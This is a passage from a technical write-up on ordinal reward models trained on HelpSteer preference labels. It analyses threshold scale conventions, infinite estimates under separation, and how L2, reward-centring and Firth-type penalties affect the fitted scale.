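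If the same pair also has a third label, −1, then s = 0 by symmetry, and the model can match the observed frequencies exactly by giving each level a probability of one third. This requires σ(−a) = 1/3, so a = ln 2, or about 0.69. Widening the middle interval further would push the probabilities of −1 and +1 below one third.

The label 0 can also come from a different pair. Suppose one pair has the labels −1 and +1, and another has the single label 0. The likelihood is highest when both reward differences are 0. It is then p²(1 − 2p), where p = σ(−a). This is largest at p = 1/3, which again gives a = ln 2.

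The same reasoning works for any number of levels. Disagreement between neighbouring levels doesn't limit either level's width, because s can stay near the threshold between them while the other thresholds move away. If a pair has labels on both sides of a level, s can't stay near both ends of the level as the level widens, so at least one of the labels becomes improbable. For example, the data limit the width of level +1 only if some pair has both a label of 0 or lower and a label of +2 or higher, no matter how many other pairs have labels split between +1 and +2.

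A finite estimate can still be far too large. Suppose one pair has the labels −1 and +1, and 100 other pairs have a single 0 each. The likelihood is now p²(1 − 2p)^100, which is largest at p = 1/102. This puts the thresholds at ±ln 101, or about ±4.6, almost seven times as far out as before. This happens because the rewards are free parameters. The fit sets s to 0 for each of the 100 pairs, as if none of their labels were due to chance, and the one conflicting pair has little weight against them.

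Some rewards can also grow without limit when all thresholds are fixed at finite values. If a pair has only the highest label, +K, the loss keeps falling as its reward difference goes to infinity. The reward difference stays finite for a pair with a single inner label, because the likelihood is highest at the midpoint of that label's interval.

This matters for HelpSteer2 because averaging can turn votes on both sides of level 0 into a single 0. Fitting the model to individual votes would preserve the conflict between them, but level 0 would be unused because annotators had no option for it. Kosmidis (2018), in *Improved estimation in cumulative link models*, cites a 1981 result by John Pratt on unused levels. If nobody uses an inner level, its two thresholds get the same estimate, so its width is zero. If nobody uses an end level, the threshold next to it goes to infinity. A model of the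 individual votes should therefore have no level 0 and a single threshold at zero. A pair with one vote for the second response and another rating the first at least "better" would then limit the width of "slightly better".

### Infinite estimates in ordinary statistics

Infinite estimates also occur in much smaller models. Kosmidis describes an experiment in which nine judges gave 72 ratings of wine bitterness on a five-level scale. No wine from grapes crushed cold got the highest rating, and no wine from grapes crushed warm got the lowest. Kosmidis fitted a model in which the effect of temperature could differ between thresholds. The software estimated the highest threshold at 28.9, with a standard error of 193,126, and reported that the fit had converged. It had stopped because the slope of the likelihood was below its tolerance of 10^(−10). A stricter tolerance and more iterations would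 have produced a larger estimate.

The reported value is therefore a product of the stopping rule, and it can mislead readers about which variables matter. *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall* (Rusch, Sablica and Hornik, 2026) fitted a logistic regression to survey data on visits to a Texas lake. Everyone who had paid the annual fee had visited, so the fee predicted a visit perfectly. Yet the software reported a p-value of 0.98 for the fee, because the standard error was even more inflated than the coefficient.

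In a model with few parameters, more data usually solve the problem. Gioia, Kenne Pagui and Salvan (2020), in *Median bias reduction in cumulative link models*, simulated ordinal data with three levels and four explanatory variables. Under the ordered logit, maximum likelihood gave infinite or coinciding estimates in 2.82% of 10,000 samples of size 50 and 0.08% of samples of size 100. But estimates can still be infinite in a very large sample. *Bounded-memory adjusted scores estimation in generalized linear models with large data sets* (2023) reports this in a probit regression with about 5.5 million observations and only 37 explanatory variables.

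Reward models benefit less from more data when it consists, as usual, of new prompts with one pair each. Each pair brings two new responses, and if the model can set their rewards freely, it gains at least as much freedom as information. More labels for existing pairs would help more, if annotators sometimes disagree by at least two levels.

Sablica and colleagues show that linear programming can detect separation before anyone fits the model. Their method requires thresholds and predictors that are linear in the parameters, which a neural network's rewards are not. But it would apply to the network's final layer if a developer froze all the earlier layers, so that the final layer's inputs were fixed. If the method found separation there, the whole network could also separate the data. Overlap would be inconclusive, because training the earlier layers further could change those inputs and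 make separation possible.

### How fast the scale grows

Even when the minimum is at infinity, training takes a finite number of steps. In the toy case with ten examples of slack 1, the gradient with respect to c is −10σ(−c), which shrinks roughly like e^(−c). With a learning rate of 0.1, each gradient descent step adds about e^(−c) to c, so after t steps c is close to ln t. Starting from zero, c reaches about 6.9 after a thousand steps and 13.8 after a million. The loss changes much faster in relative terms, falling roughly as 10/t.

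Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove the general version for linear models. On separable data, with a small enough fixed learning rate, the weights grow in proportion to log t and the loss falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of training steps. The weights converge to the direction that maximises the smallest slack for a given length of the weight vector. For almost all datasets, the error in direction shrinks only like 1/log t.

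Their theorem applies directly to the all-threshold loss if the network below the final layer is frozen and gradient descent updates the thresholds directly. Each threshold term is then an ordinary logistic loss whose argument is linear in the final layer's weights and the thresholds. The theorem doesn't cover the negative log-likelihood, but similar growth is likely there because that loss has the same exponential tail for correctly placed pairs. The theorem also doesn't cover deep networks whose lower layers are still changing.

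The optimiser also affects the result. Soudry and colleagues note that adaptive methods such as Adam can lead to a different direction. Adam divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so in the toy case its steps would stay roughly the same length as the gradient shrinks. The scale would then grow almost in proportion to the number of steps, at least until the gradient became negligible. Two developers with the same separable data can therefore get very different scales if they use different optimisers or stop training at different times.

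A growing scale can hurt predictions on new data while the training loss is still falling. Some held-out pairs will be outside their intervals, and their loss grows linearly with c. Soudry and colleagues point out that validation loss can rise even as the direction of the weights improves. Accuracy under the interval rule would not reveal the problem.

### The unpenalised run on HelpSteer3

Afsharrad and colleagues tested the prediction by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on HelpSteer3 with symmetric thresholds, the negative log-likelihood and no penalty. The thresholds grew throughout training, and the outermost ones grew most. Rewards for preferred responses kept rising and rewards for the other responses kept falling, on the training data and even more so on the evaluation data. In otherwise similar runs with an L2 penalty on the thresholds, both levelled off.

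They regard the growth as empirical confirmation of Theorem 3.1. The theorem would lead us to expect this growth, but they do not show that its premise held, namely that some setting places every training pair in its interval. For the same base model and dataset, they report that exact accuracy on the training data reached about 85%. On HelpSteer2 it was 60.2% across 8,677 pairs after five epochs. If they measured accuracy with the interval rule, about 15% of the pairs in the first case and 40% in the second were still outside their intervals. They do not report this accuracy for the unpenalised run.

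Some pairs can be misplaced at one point in training even if the data are separable, since the network might have placed them correctly later. But while they remain misplaced, scaling up those rewards and thresholds can't keep lowering the loss forever. At least three explanations fit the observed growth. The network may have been moving toward separating the data. The data may have been quasi-completely separated, so that some thresholds diverged while some pairs stayed misplaced. Or the best scale may have been finite but larger than the run had reached. That scale may also have increased as the network fitted more pairs, just as the best c in the toy case rises from ln 9 to ln 99 when the share of correct examples rises from 90% to 99%.

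The faster growth of the outer thresholds doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Multiplying thresholds of 0.5 and 2 by 10 moves the first by 4.5 and the second by 18, so the outer threshold moves further even under pure rescaling. The ratio between thresholds would be more informative, because pure rescaling leaves it constant.

A more direct check would be to freeze the model at several points in training and fit only c to the training labels. The loss is convex in c, so there are no misleading local minima. If the best c is infinite, the model has already separated the data. If it is finite but well above 1, rescaling alone would still lower the training loss. If it stays close to 1 while the thresholds continue to grow, the growth comes from changes in how the network arranges the pairs.

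## What can be fixed to set the scale, and are the choices equivalent?

A developer can set the scale by fixing any one quantity in reward units, such as the noise scale, a threshold gap or the standard deviation of the reward differences. If everything else stays free, these choices are equivalent because they allow the same label probabilities. They are no longer equivalent if the developer fixes two such quantities at once. None of these choices prevents the model from diverging on separable data.

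### Converting between conventions

Switching conventions means multiplying s, the thresholds and q by a common factor c. This factor is the value that the new convention sets for the quantity it fixes, divided by that quantity's current value. In the running example, s = 1, the positive thresholds are 0.5 and 2, and q = 1. Fixing the first positive threshold at 1 gives c = 1/0.5 = 2, so the positive thresholds become 1 and 4, and s and q both become 2.

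| What the convention fixes | c | s | ζ_1 | ζ_2 | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise scale at 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of the noise at 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 1.10 | 0.55 |
| First threshold at 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Outer thresholds at ±1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation of reward differences at 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |

The last row assumes that the reward differences originally have a standard deviation of 2 across the training pairs. Level +1 has a probability of 0.354 in every row.

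The first two rows differ because a logistic distribution with q = 1 has a standard deviation of π/√3 (about 1.81). Software for the ordered probit usually fixes the standard deviation itself at 1, which lets analysts read effects as standardised differences. Kurz (2021), in *Notes on the Bayesian cumulative probit*, fitted such a model to 200 people's answers to five questions about neuroticism. The latent mean was 0.22 lower for men than for women, which matches the standardised difference between their average ratings.

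The anchor has to be a quantity that changes when the scale is multiplied by a positive factor c. Fixing a threshold at 0 does not set the scale, because 0 times c is still 0. Fixing ζ_1 at 1 works if the thresholds are symmetric, since ζ_1 is then always positive. With asymmetric thresholds, a strong position effect could make ζ_1 negative, and no rescaling would bring it to 1. The gap between two thresholds is a safer anchor because it is always positive.

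### Keeping the latent scale in rating units

Some psychologists fix the two outermost thresholds of an ordered probit model so that the latent scale resembles the rating scale. This makes the model easier to interpret for researchers who are used to averaging ratings. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, surveyed articles in three psychology journals that mentioned the term "Likert" and found that every article that analysed ordinal data treated the ratings as ordinary numbers. They showed that this can reverse which of two groups appears to have the higher mean, and recommended ordered probit models instead.

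*Ordinal Predicted Variable*, a tutorial chapter based on John Kruschke's textbook, explains the convention. For ratings from 1 to 7, the lowest threshold is 1.5 and the highest 6.5, and the analyst estimates the mean, the standard deviation and the other thresholds. If z_1 and z_2 are two thresholds on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and y_1 and y_2 are the same thresholds in rating units, then

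standard deviation = (y_1 − y_2) / (z_1 − z_2) and mean = y_1 − z_1 × standard deviation.

In the chapter's first example, with 100 ratings, the outer thresholds are 0.18 and 2.58 on the standard scale. In rating units, the latent standard deviation is therefore 5/2.40, or about 2.08, and the latent mean is about 1.13. (The chapter's code leaves the standard deviation out of the formula for the mean, which would give 1.32.) The ratings themselves average 1.95, which is higher than the latent mean because nobody can give a rating below 1, however low their latent response.

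A reward model with labels from −K to K would have its outer thresholds at ±(K − 0.5), which is ±2.5 for the HelpSteer labels. Fixing two thresholds can set the location as well as the scale. An ordinary ordinal regression needs two constraints because both are arbitrary. Jackman's *Models for Ordered Outcomes* lists three ways to set both: fix the variance and one threshold, fix the variance and drop the intercept, or fix two thresholds and leave the variance and intercept free.

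In a comparison model, s = 0 already means that the rewards are equal, and suitable data identify the location. If the thresholds are symmetric, fixing both outer thresholds is a single constraint. If they are asymmetric, fixing both also forces them to be equally far from zero, which might not fit the data. Fixing only the distance between them, at 2K − 1, avoids this assumption.

### Normalisation or restriction

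A constraint is a normalisation if every setting of the model has exactly one equivalent that satisfies it. If some settings have no such equivalent, the constraint is a restriction, because it excludes predictions that the model could otherwise make.

*Identification and Scaling of Latent Variables in Ordinal Factor Analysis* (Merkle, Winter and Fitzsimmons, 2025) applies the same reasoning to models in which several questionnaire items measure an underlying trait. Each item's latent response and each trait have an arbitrary location and scale, so a model with seven items and one trait needs 16 constraints. Researchers commonly fix the trait's mean at 0 and its variance at 1. Merkle and colleagues instead make the loadings, which describe how strongly each item depends on the trait, average 1, and place the middle thresholds near the middle of the rating scale. In a survey of 392 people's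 attitudes to science, their scaling roughly doubled every loading, for example from 0.60 to 1.18 and from 0.33 to 0.64, but the ratios between loadings stayed the same apart from rounding.

One constraint is enough to set the scale of a comparison model with symmetric thresholds and a free noise scale q. Fixing ζ_1 at 1 is a normalisation, because rescaling by c = 1/ζ_1, and by no other c, converts any setting to this form. But if q is already fixed at 1, the model can no longer be rescaled, so fixing a gap as well is a restriction. With q = 1, the probability of a tie is highest for two equally good responses, where it is 2σ(ζ_1) − 1. This is 0.46 if ζ_1 is 1 and 0.24 if it is 0.5. With q free, the maximum is 2σ(ζ_1/q) − 1, which can take any value between 0 and 1 even if ζ_1 is fixed at 1.

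This restriction also affects the rewards. Suppose all reward differences have the same size. With q = 1 and ζ_1 = 0.5, a tie rate of 22%, as in HelpSteer2, requires differences of 0.68, and the response with the higher reward then wins 70% of the untied comparisons. With ζ_1 = 1, the differences have to be 2.0, and the higher-reward response wins 94%. The developer's choice of threshold therefore affects how reliable the annotators appear to be. With q free, the model could match both the tie rate and the actual share of wins.

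Fixing several gaps restricts the model even if q is free. Whole-number ratings suggest equal spacing, with thresholds at 0.5 and 1.5. Their ratio is 3, and rescaling can't change it, so these thresholds can't match the running example, where the ratio is 4. Merkle and colleagues find that equally spaced thresholds and equal loadings bring the estimated trait close to a person's average rating, but they consider this model too constrained for many practical uses.

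Standardising the reward differences is likewise a normalisation only if q is free. If q = 1 and the reward differences follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, annotators making binary comparisons would choose the higher-reward response only about 67% of the time on average. A model with both constraints could not represent a dataset with much clearer preferences.

Afsharrad and colleagues describe an alternative training procedure with a milder constraint, which keeps neighbouring thresholds at least a small distance apart. With q = 1, this excludes only very narrow levels. It doesn't set the scale, because multiplying the thresholds by a number above 1 widens every gap and so still satisfies the constraint.

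### Divergence under each convention

A normalisation doesn't change which predictions are possible, so it can't give separable data a finite optimum. If the gap is fixed and the noise scale q is free, q goes to zero instead of the rewards and thresholds going to infinity. Dividing q by 10 lowers the loss exactly as much as multiplying the rewards and thresholds by 10.

Training speed can differ, however. In the toy case with ten examples of slack 1, c reaches about 13.8 after a million steps. If the developer instead keeps the slacks at 1 and trains log q with the same learning rate, 1/q reaches about 20 after a million steps. Two equivalent models can therefore make different predictions after the same number of steps.

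Fixing a gap while q = 1 limits growth in only part of the model. Suppose ζ_1 is fixed at 0.5, ζ_2 is free and each pair can have any reward difference. The loss for a tie can't fall below 1.41. But for a pair labeled +1, training can increase ζ_2 and move s far from both ends of the label's interval, so that the label's probability approaches 1. For a pair labeled +2, s can grow beyond ζ_2. The ratio ζ_2/ζ_1 therefore diverges, whereas pure rescaling would have kept it at 4. In this case, fixing the gap makes the relative widths of the levels less informative. An L2 penalty instead changes the loss that training minimises.

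### Hand-set margins as known distances

We can read Llama 2's margins of 0, 1, 2 and 3 as the known reward differences at which the four grades begin. This fixes the ratios between the thresholds as well as their scale. Because q is also 1, the ordered logit with these thresholds could never give an inner level a probability above 2σ(0.5) − 1, or 0.24. Even with unlimited data, it could never confidently predict that annotators would choose "better" over the neighbouring grades.

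Meta's second set of margins is one third the size of the first. Since σ(s − m/3) = σ((3s − m)/3), using the second set is equivalent to using the first with rewards three times as large and q = 3. Meta was therefore in effect comparing two noise scales. The nearly identical average accuracies are weak evidence about which scale is right, because accuracy depends only on how the model ranks the responses.

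Margins would be a better anchor if someone had measured them independently of the labels, for example by counting how many more errors one response contains than the other. The developer could then leave q free, and Khorasani and colleagues give a condition under which known margins determine q.

### Bounded returns and matched proportions

*Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) sets the scale by bounding the returns, which are the total rewards of an agent's trajectories. People rate single trajectories, for example as "bad", "ok" or "good". The method subtracts the lowest return in the rated data from every return and divides by the range, so the normalised returns R run from 0 to 1.

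It then places the boundaries so that the number of trajectories in each class matches the number that people assigned to it. Suppose people rated three of ten trajectories "bad", five "ok" and two "good". The boundaries then lie midway between the third- and fourth-lowest returns and midway between the eighth- and ninth-lowest. The trajectories in a class need not be the ones that people put there. White and colleagues consider matching the proportions useful because people may differ greatly in how often they use each rating.

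The probability of class i, with boundaries R_i and R_(i+1), is proportional to

exp(−k(R − R_i)(R − R_(i+1))),

where the developer chooses k by hand. The exponent is positive only when R lies inside the interval, so the class that contains R is always the most probable. With two classes and a boundary at b, the probability of the higher class simplifies to σ(k(R − b)). This is an ordered logit with noise scale 1/k.

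Bounding the returns would only choose a unit if k were free, but with k fixed it also limits how high the predicted probabilities can be. At k = 1 and b = 0.5, the best trajectory has a probability of only 0.62 of getting the higher rating. With six equally wide classes and the same k, the worst trajectory has a probability of 0.22 of getting the lowest rating.

In *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Rose, White and colleagues (2025) interpret k as the rater's confidence. They tested values from 0.1 to 10 on three simulated movement tasks with synthetic ratings. On a walking task with two rating classes, agents earned an average reward of 889 at k = 0.1, 923 at k = 1 and 839 at k = 10. For a four-legged robot with six classes, the averages at the same k values were 228, 478 and 381, but the reported uncertainties all exceeded 100. Rose and colleagues recommend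 values near 1. If the returns were unbounded, the reward network could compensate for a different k by rescaling its output.

Choosing thresholds to match the label proportions ignores the noise in the labels, which would also be a problem with comparisons. Suppose the reward differences and the noise both follow a standard normal distribution and the true thresholds are at ±1. About 52% of the labels are then ties, but 52% of the reward differences fall within ±0.71, so matching proportions would put the thresholds there. Afsharrad and colleagues tried setting thresholds at quantiles of the reward differences for reward models they had already trained, and found that fitting the thresholds by likelihood consistently worked better.

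### Comparing training runs

Fixing q at 1 makes the annotators' noise the unit, so equal reward differences in two runs mean equal choice probabilities but not necessarily equal differences in quality. Fixing ζ_1 at 1 instead makes the unit the reward difference at which annotators have an even chance of calling the first response at least "slightly better". This unit is comparable between careful and erratic annotators who understand "slightly better" in the same way, but not between questionnaires that word the grade differently.

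The outermost threshold provides a similar unit, but its estimate may depend on a few extreme labels. In the first example in *Ordinal Predicted Variable*, where high ratings were rare, the standard error was 0.40 for the highest threshold and 0.13 for the lowest. Any error in the threshold used as the unit carries over to every reward the developer converts with it.

Fixing the standard deviation of the reward differences makes runs comparable only if the developer computes it on the same reference pairs in every run. Otherwise, a dataset of similar responses would inflate the rewards, because dividing by a smaller standard deviation gives larger numbers. This anchor also works for reward models without thresholds. Bounding returns between 0 and 1 is more fragile because the unit depends on only two trajectories, those with the lowest and highest returns. If returns run from 0 to 10 and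 a new trajectory reaches 20, all the other normalised returns halve. Rose and colleagues normalise within each batch, so a trajectory's value can change from one batch to the next.

The choice of convention also matters if the developer wants two runs to share thresholds. Suppose two groups of annotators use the same boundaries, but one group is twice as noisy as the other. With q = 1 in both runs, the noisier group's thresholds are half as large, but with ζ_1 = 1 the thresholds are 1 and 4 for both. Either convention fits both groups if the runs are separate. But if the developer requires equal thresholds, fixing q = 1 in both runs excludes the correct model, whereas fixing ζ_1 and leaving q free does not. Wu and Estabrook (2016), in *Identification of Confirmatory Factor Analysis Models of Different Levels of Invariance*, describe the same problem in factor models, where a harmless convention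 can become a restriction once researchers assume some parameters are equal across groups.

A threshold anchor also helps compare runs that stopped at different points while the scale was still growing. Suppose that, with q = 1 in both runs, the later run's rewards and thresholds are exactly twice those of the earlier run. Converting both runs to ζ_1 = 1 makes their rewards and thresholds identical. The runs then differ only in q, which is half as large in the later run.

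## What does an L2 penalty on the thresholds do?

To stop the thresholds from growing without limit, Afsharrad and colleagues add an L2 penalty, a multiple of the sum of the squared thresholds. Training then minimises

(sum of the losses over all pairs) + λ(ζ_(−K)² + … + ζ_(−1)² + ζ_1² + … + ζ_K²),

where the developer chooses the constant λ. This gives the thresholds a finite optimum, but its scale depends partly on λ and on the number of training pairs.

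The penalty applies only to the thresholds, but the loss ties the rewards to them. With thresholds at 0.5 and 2, a pair labelled +1 has its lowest loss, 1.03, when the reward difference s is 1.25, the midpoint of the interval. If s rose to 5 with the same thresholds, the loss would be 3.31. A reward difference in an inner level can therefore only grow if the thresholds move apart, which increases the penalty.

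### The selected scale

Take the earlier toy case, but with 1,000 examples of slack 1 instead of ten, and with thresholds at −1 and 1. After we multiply everything by c, the objective is

1000 log(1 + e^(−c)) + 2λc².

Setting its derivative to zero gives 1000σ(−c) = 4λc. As c grows, the left side falls and the right side rises, so the equation has exactly one solution. The solution is about 6.0 for λ = 0.1, 4.1 for λ = 1 and 2.3 for λ = 10.

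For n examples and a fairly large c, σ(−c) is close to e^(−c), and taking logarithms gives

c ≈ ln(n / 4λ) − ln c.

The scale therefore depends roughly on the logarithm of λ. The number of examples matters just as much, since 10,000 examples with λ = 1 give the same scale as 1,000 with λ = 0.1. *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for linear classifiers with an exponential loss and a penalty on all the weights. For almost all separable datasets, as λ goes to zero, the weights equal ln(1/λ) times a fixed vector plus an error that grows only like ln ln(1/λ).

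The model gives the correct side a probability of 99.8%, 98.4% and 90.8% at the three scales, although the labels are the same each time. On separable data, the developer's choice of λ therefore also affects how reliable the annotators appear. The table shows how the result changes if the developer averages the loss over examples instead of summing it, or if 100 of the 1,000 examples have a slack of −1.

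| λ | c, summed loss | c, averaged loss | c, summed loss, 10% misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | infinite | 2.20 |
| 0.1 | 6.0 | 0.78 | 2.19 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 0.12 | 2.11 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.012 | 1.62 |

Averaging divides the loss by 1,000 but leaves the penalty unchanged, which has the same effect as multiplying λ by 1,000. The penalty then dominates, and c is close to 1/(8λ) for the two larger values of λ, so it no longer varies logarithmically with λ.

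In the last column, the best scale is finite even without a penalty. Setting λ = 10 lowers the probability of the correct side from 90% to 84%, although its true share is 90%. This bias shrinks as the dataset grows, because the loss increasingly outweighs the penalty. On separable data, more examples keep raising the scale instead.

Anyone reusing the λ values of Afsharrad and colleagues needs to know whether the loss is summed or averaged. Their written objective sums the loss over the dataset, but their training algorithm adds the full penalty to the loss of every batch. For the 8,677 training pairs of HelpSteer2, λ = 0.1 in the algorithm corresponds to about 868 in the written objective if the batch loss is an average over pairs, and to about 14 if it is a sum over the 64 pairs in a batch.

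### What the penalty leaves undetermined

An L2 penalty on the thresholds keeps them finite, but it does not always keep the rewards finite. Afsharrad and colleagues write that the penalty ensures a finite optimal solution. However, even with fixed thresholds, the loss for a pair with the highest label keeps falling as s grows, so the penalised objective has no minimum if the model can set each pair's reward difference freely.

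The gradient on such a pair shrinks quickly as s grows. If the highest threshold is 2, the gradient is σ(2 − s), which is 0.047 at s = 5 and 0.0003 at s = 10. A network also uses the same weights for all pairs, so it may not be able to raise the outermost reward differences without moving others out of their intervals. In practice the rewards may look stable, but those in the outermost levels can still depend on when training stopped.

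The penalty also affects the relative widths of the levels. With thresholds at ±0.5 and ±2, the outer two account for 94% of the penalty, so it pulls them inwards much harder than the inner two. Consider again a model that can set every reward difference freely, with K = 2, the negative log-likelihood, a summed loss and λ = 1. If 1,000 pairs have the label 0 and 1,000 have −1 or +1, the best thresholds are about ±3.6 and ±10.0. If only 100 pairs have −1 or +1, they are about ±3.9 and ±6.6, and level +1 is less than half as wide. Neither result depends on the annotators' actual boundaries. Common labels get wider intervals because widening them reduces the loss more. A real reward network has less freedom, but the closer it comes to separating its training data, the less one can learn from its thresholds about how annotators understand the grades.

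If the thresholds are asymmetric, the penalty also determines their location. When the thresholds and all the reward differences can shift together without worsening the fit, as is nearly true in HelpSteer2 if each response has its own reward, the penalty is smallest when the thresholds average zero. It would then move an overall preference for the first or second position from the thresholds into the rewards.

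### The penalised training runs

Afsharrad and colleagues searched over λ values of 0, 0.1, 1, 2, 5 and 10. They report that training was unstable below 0.1, that the thresholds were overly constrained above 10, and that the best value varied between 0.1 and 5 with the model and dataset. These limits are rough, because the only listed value below 0.1 is zero and none is above 10.

In the penalised runs on HelpSteer3, the thresholds settled within the first 100,000 steps with λ = 1 and took longer with λ = 0.1. The inner thresholds stabilised before the outer ones at every setting. A step here must be smaller than a weight update, because 40,476 pairs, eight epochs and batches of 64 would give only about 5,000 updates. If a step is one pair, 100,000 steps are about two and a half passes through the data.

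At λ = 0.1, the thresholds moved in jumps, staying nearly constant in between. The outermost thresholds jumped the most. Afsharrad and colleagues suggest that the model was learning better ways to separate the levels, but they did not test this. The jumps may instead have come at the start of new epochs, when the network was trained again on pairs it had already partly memorised. Plotting the jumps against the epoch boundaries would be an easy way to check.

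They found the reward predictions less reliable during the jumps and excluded checkpoints from those periods when choosing a model to evaluate. A developer who stops training after a fixed number of steps might end up with one of the excluded checkpoints. From the remaining checkpoints, they chose the one that most often gave the preferred response the higher reward on validation data. This criterion doesn't depend on the common scale factor, so it can't show whether the penalty selected a good scale.

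On the training data, preferred responses ended with rewards of around 0 to 2, and the others with around −4 to −2. On the evaluation data, the ranges were 0 to 2 and −2 to −1. Rewards were only slightly smaller in magnitude with λ = 1 than with λ = 0.1. The penalty therefore worked as intended, at least for the length of these runs.

### Penalising the network's weights

Weight decay pulls the network's weights towards zero. A strong enough penalty on the final layer's weights would limit the reward scale if the layer's inputs stayed the same, but the network can also increase the scale by changing those inputs.

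In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that this happens in ordinary Bradley-Terry training. In four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, the length of the final layer's weight vector stayed close to its initial value of 1. The distance between that layer's inputs for the preferred and rejected responses grew throughout training in the two models where they tracked it. Weight decay on the final layer alone would have done little to stop this growth.

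Afsharrad and colleagues tried weight decay on the reward model and found no improvement, possibly because their learning rate was so low. In the common form of weight decay, each update shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay coefficient. With their learning rate of 10^(−6) and a coefficient of 0.1, 5,000 updates would shrink the weights by only about 0.05%, so the result is weak evidence against stronger weight decay.

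### Penalising the rewards

Developers more often penalise the rewards themselves, usually to centre them around zero. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, add a small multiple of (r⁺ + r⁻)² to the loss, where r⁺ and r⁻ are the rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. They wanted to combine several reward models, for example by taking the median of their scores, but that median is meaningless if each model adds a different constant to the rewards for a prompt.

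This penalty doesn't limit reward differences. If μ is the average of the two rewards and s is their difference, then r⁺ = μ + s/2 and r⁻ = μ − s/2, so the square of their sum is 4μ², which doesn't depend on s. For example, rewards of 50 and −50 get the same penalty as rewards of 1 and −1.

Evidence on whether centring improves a reward model is mixed. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) uses the same penalty for a model that scores mathematical reasoning, and reports that the penalty helps the model separate good from bad responses more clearly. The penalty could have that effect by removing arbitrary differences between prompts, without changing any reward difference between responses to the same prompt. *BaseReward* (2025) trains reward models for images and text. Its performance generally fell as the weight of the penalty rose from 0 to 0.1, so the final model omits the penalty.

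Hong and colleagues instead penalise the square of the average reward in a batch, and argue that this restrains extreme rewards. But s also cancels out of this average, because each pair adds s/2 and subtracts s/2. (Their formula gives a gradient proportional to the batch average, but the gradient they print is proportional to each response's own reward.) Their models generalised better with the penalty, and accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, rose by more than 5%. This may be partly because the lengths of the final layer's input vectors varied less, but the penalty doesn't directly bound the scale of reward differences.

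Penalising (r⁺)² + (r⁻)² would bound the reward difference s = r⁺ − r⁻, because the sum equals 2μ² + s²/2, where μ is the pair's mean reward. It would also limit the difference for pairs in the outermost levels, which a threshold penalty does not. For identical binary pairs that a Bradley-Terry model ranks correctly, the optimal difference satisfies σ(−s) = λs, which gives about 1.6 for λ = 0.1 and 3.4 for λ = 0.01. These values don't depend on the number of pairs, because the penalty is applied to each pair. The drawback in an ordinal model is that "much better" pairs, which need the largest reward differences, incur the largest penalties.

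Hong and colleagues also tested two losses that limit how strongly training pushes up the reward scale. One divides the reward difference by √((r⁺)² + (r⁻)²), so doubling both rewards doesn't change the loss. But the result can't exceed √2, so the predicted probability of a preference can't exceed 0.80. The other is a hinge loss, which is zero once the reward difference reaches a chosen margin. The all-threshold loss also has a hinge version, with penalty max(0, 1 − slack) for each threshold. On separable data it reaches zero at a finite scale, after which it no longer pushes the scale up. But the hinge loss doesn't come from a probability model, and any larger scale also gives zero loss, so it can't identify the annotators' noise.

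### Priors on the gaps

An L2 penalty can also be read as a prior on the thresholds. If the loss is a summed negative log-likelihood and the thresholds are symmetric, minimising the penalised loss gives the most probable parameters under a normal prior on each positive threshold, restricted to thresholds in increasing order. Before that restriction, the prior has mean 0 and variance 1/(4λ), so its standard deviation is 0.5 when λ = 1. Few developers would choose a prior centred on zero, because it favours levels with almost no width.

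A prior on the gaps avoids this. Afsharrad and colleagues compute each threshold gap as the exponential of a parameter α, so the developer could choose a plausible gap g and penalise (α − log g)². This discourages both very narrow and very wide levels. But the penalty restrains growth only weakly, because doubling a gap adds 0.69 to α. In the toy case with 1,000 correctly placed examples, a penalty of λ(log c)² gives a scale of about 10.0, 7.5 and 5.0 for λ = 0.1, 1 and 10.

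Penalising the thresholds gives a different fitted model from penalising the gaps between them, even though both describe the same thresholds. Kosmidis raises this as a general objection to L2 penalties in ordinal regression. He adds that the choice of λ depends on the selection criterion, such as classification error or likelihood, and even on the number of cross-validation folds.

### Bias-reducing penalties

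Statisticians have a method that needs no λ. David Firth proposed it in 1993 to reduce the bias of maximum likelihood estimates in small samples. For logistic regression, it maximises

log-likelihood + ½ log det(information matrix),

where the information matrix measures how precisely the data determine the parameters. As the scale grows, the predicted probabilities approach 0 and 1, the determinant approaches zero, and its logarithm goes to minus infinity. The optimum is therefore finite even on separable data.

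*Mean and median bias reduction* (Kosmidis, 2022) applies Firth's method to 100 observations that two variables separate completely. Ordinary software stopped at coefficients of 62.6 and 132.2, with standard errors above 20,000. Firth's method gave coefficients of 5.3 and 11.2, with standard errors of 2.0 and 4.0. The ratio between the coefficients hardly changed, so the method mainly corrected the scale.

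For the toy case with n correctly placed examples, the method gives c = ln(2n + 1), which is 7.6 for n = 1,000. This is the same as adding half an example on each side of the threshold. The selected scale still grows with the amount of data, but the developer no longer chooses it by hand. If 100 of the 1,000 examples are misplaced, the method gives 2.19, very close to the unpenalised 2.20.

Kosmidis's earlier paper extends the method to the ordered logit, where it adjusts the label counts by amounts that depend on the parameters. The estimates were finite in all the cases he examined. The method also gives the same fitted model whether the analyst works with thresholds or gaps. However, it shrinks the fit towards a model in which only the two end levels occur, as a strong L2 penalty on the thresholds would.

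The information matrix has a row and a column for every parameter, so the method can't be used on a network with billions of parameters. A developer could freeze the rest of the network and apply the method only to the thresholds and the final layer. This would give the final layer a finite scale, but wouldn't undo any memorisation in the layers below.

### Early stopping

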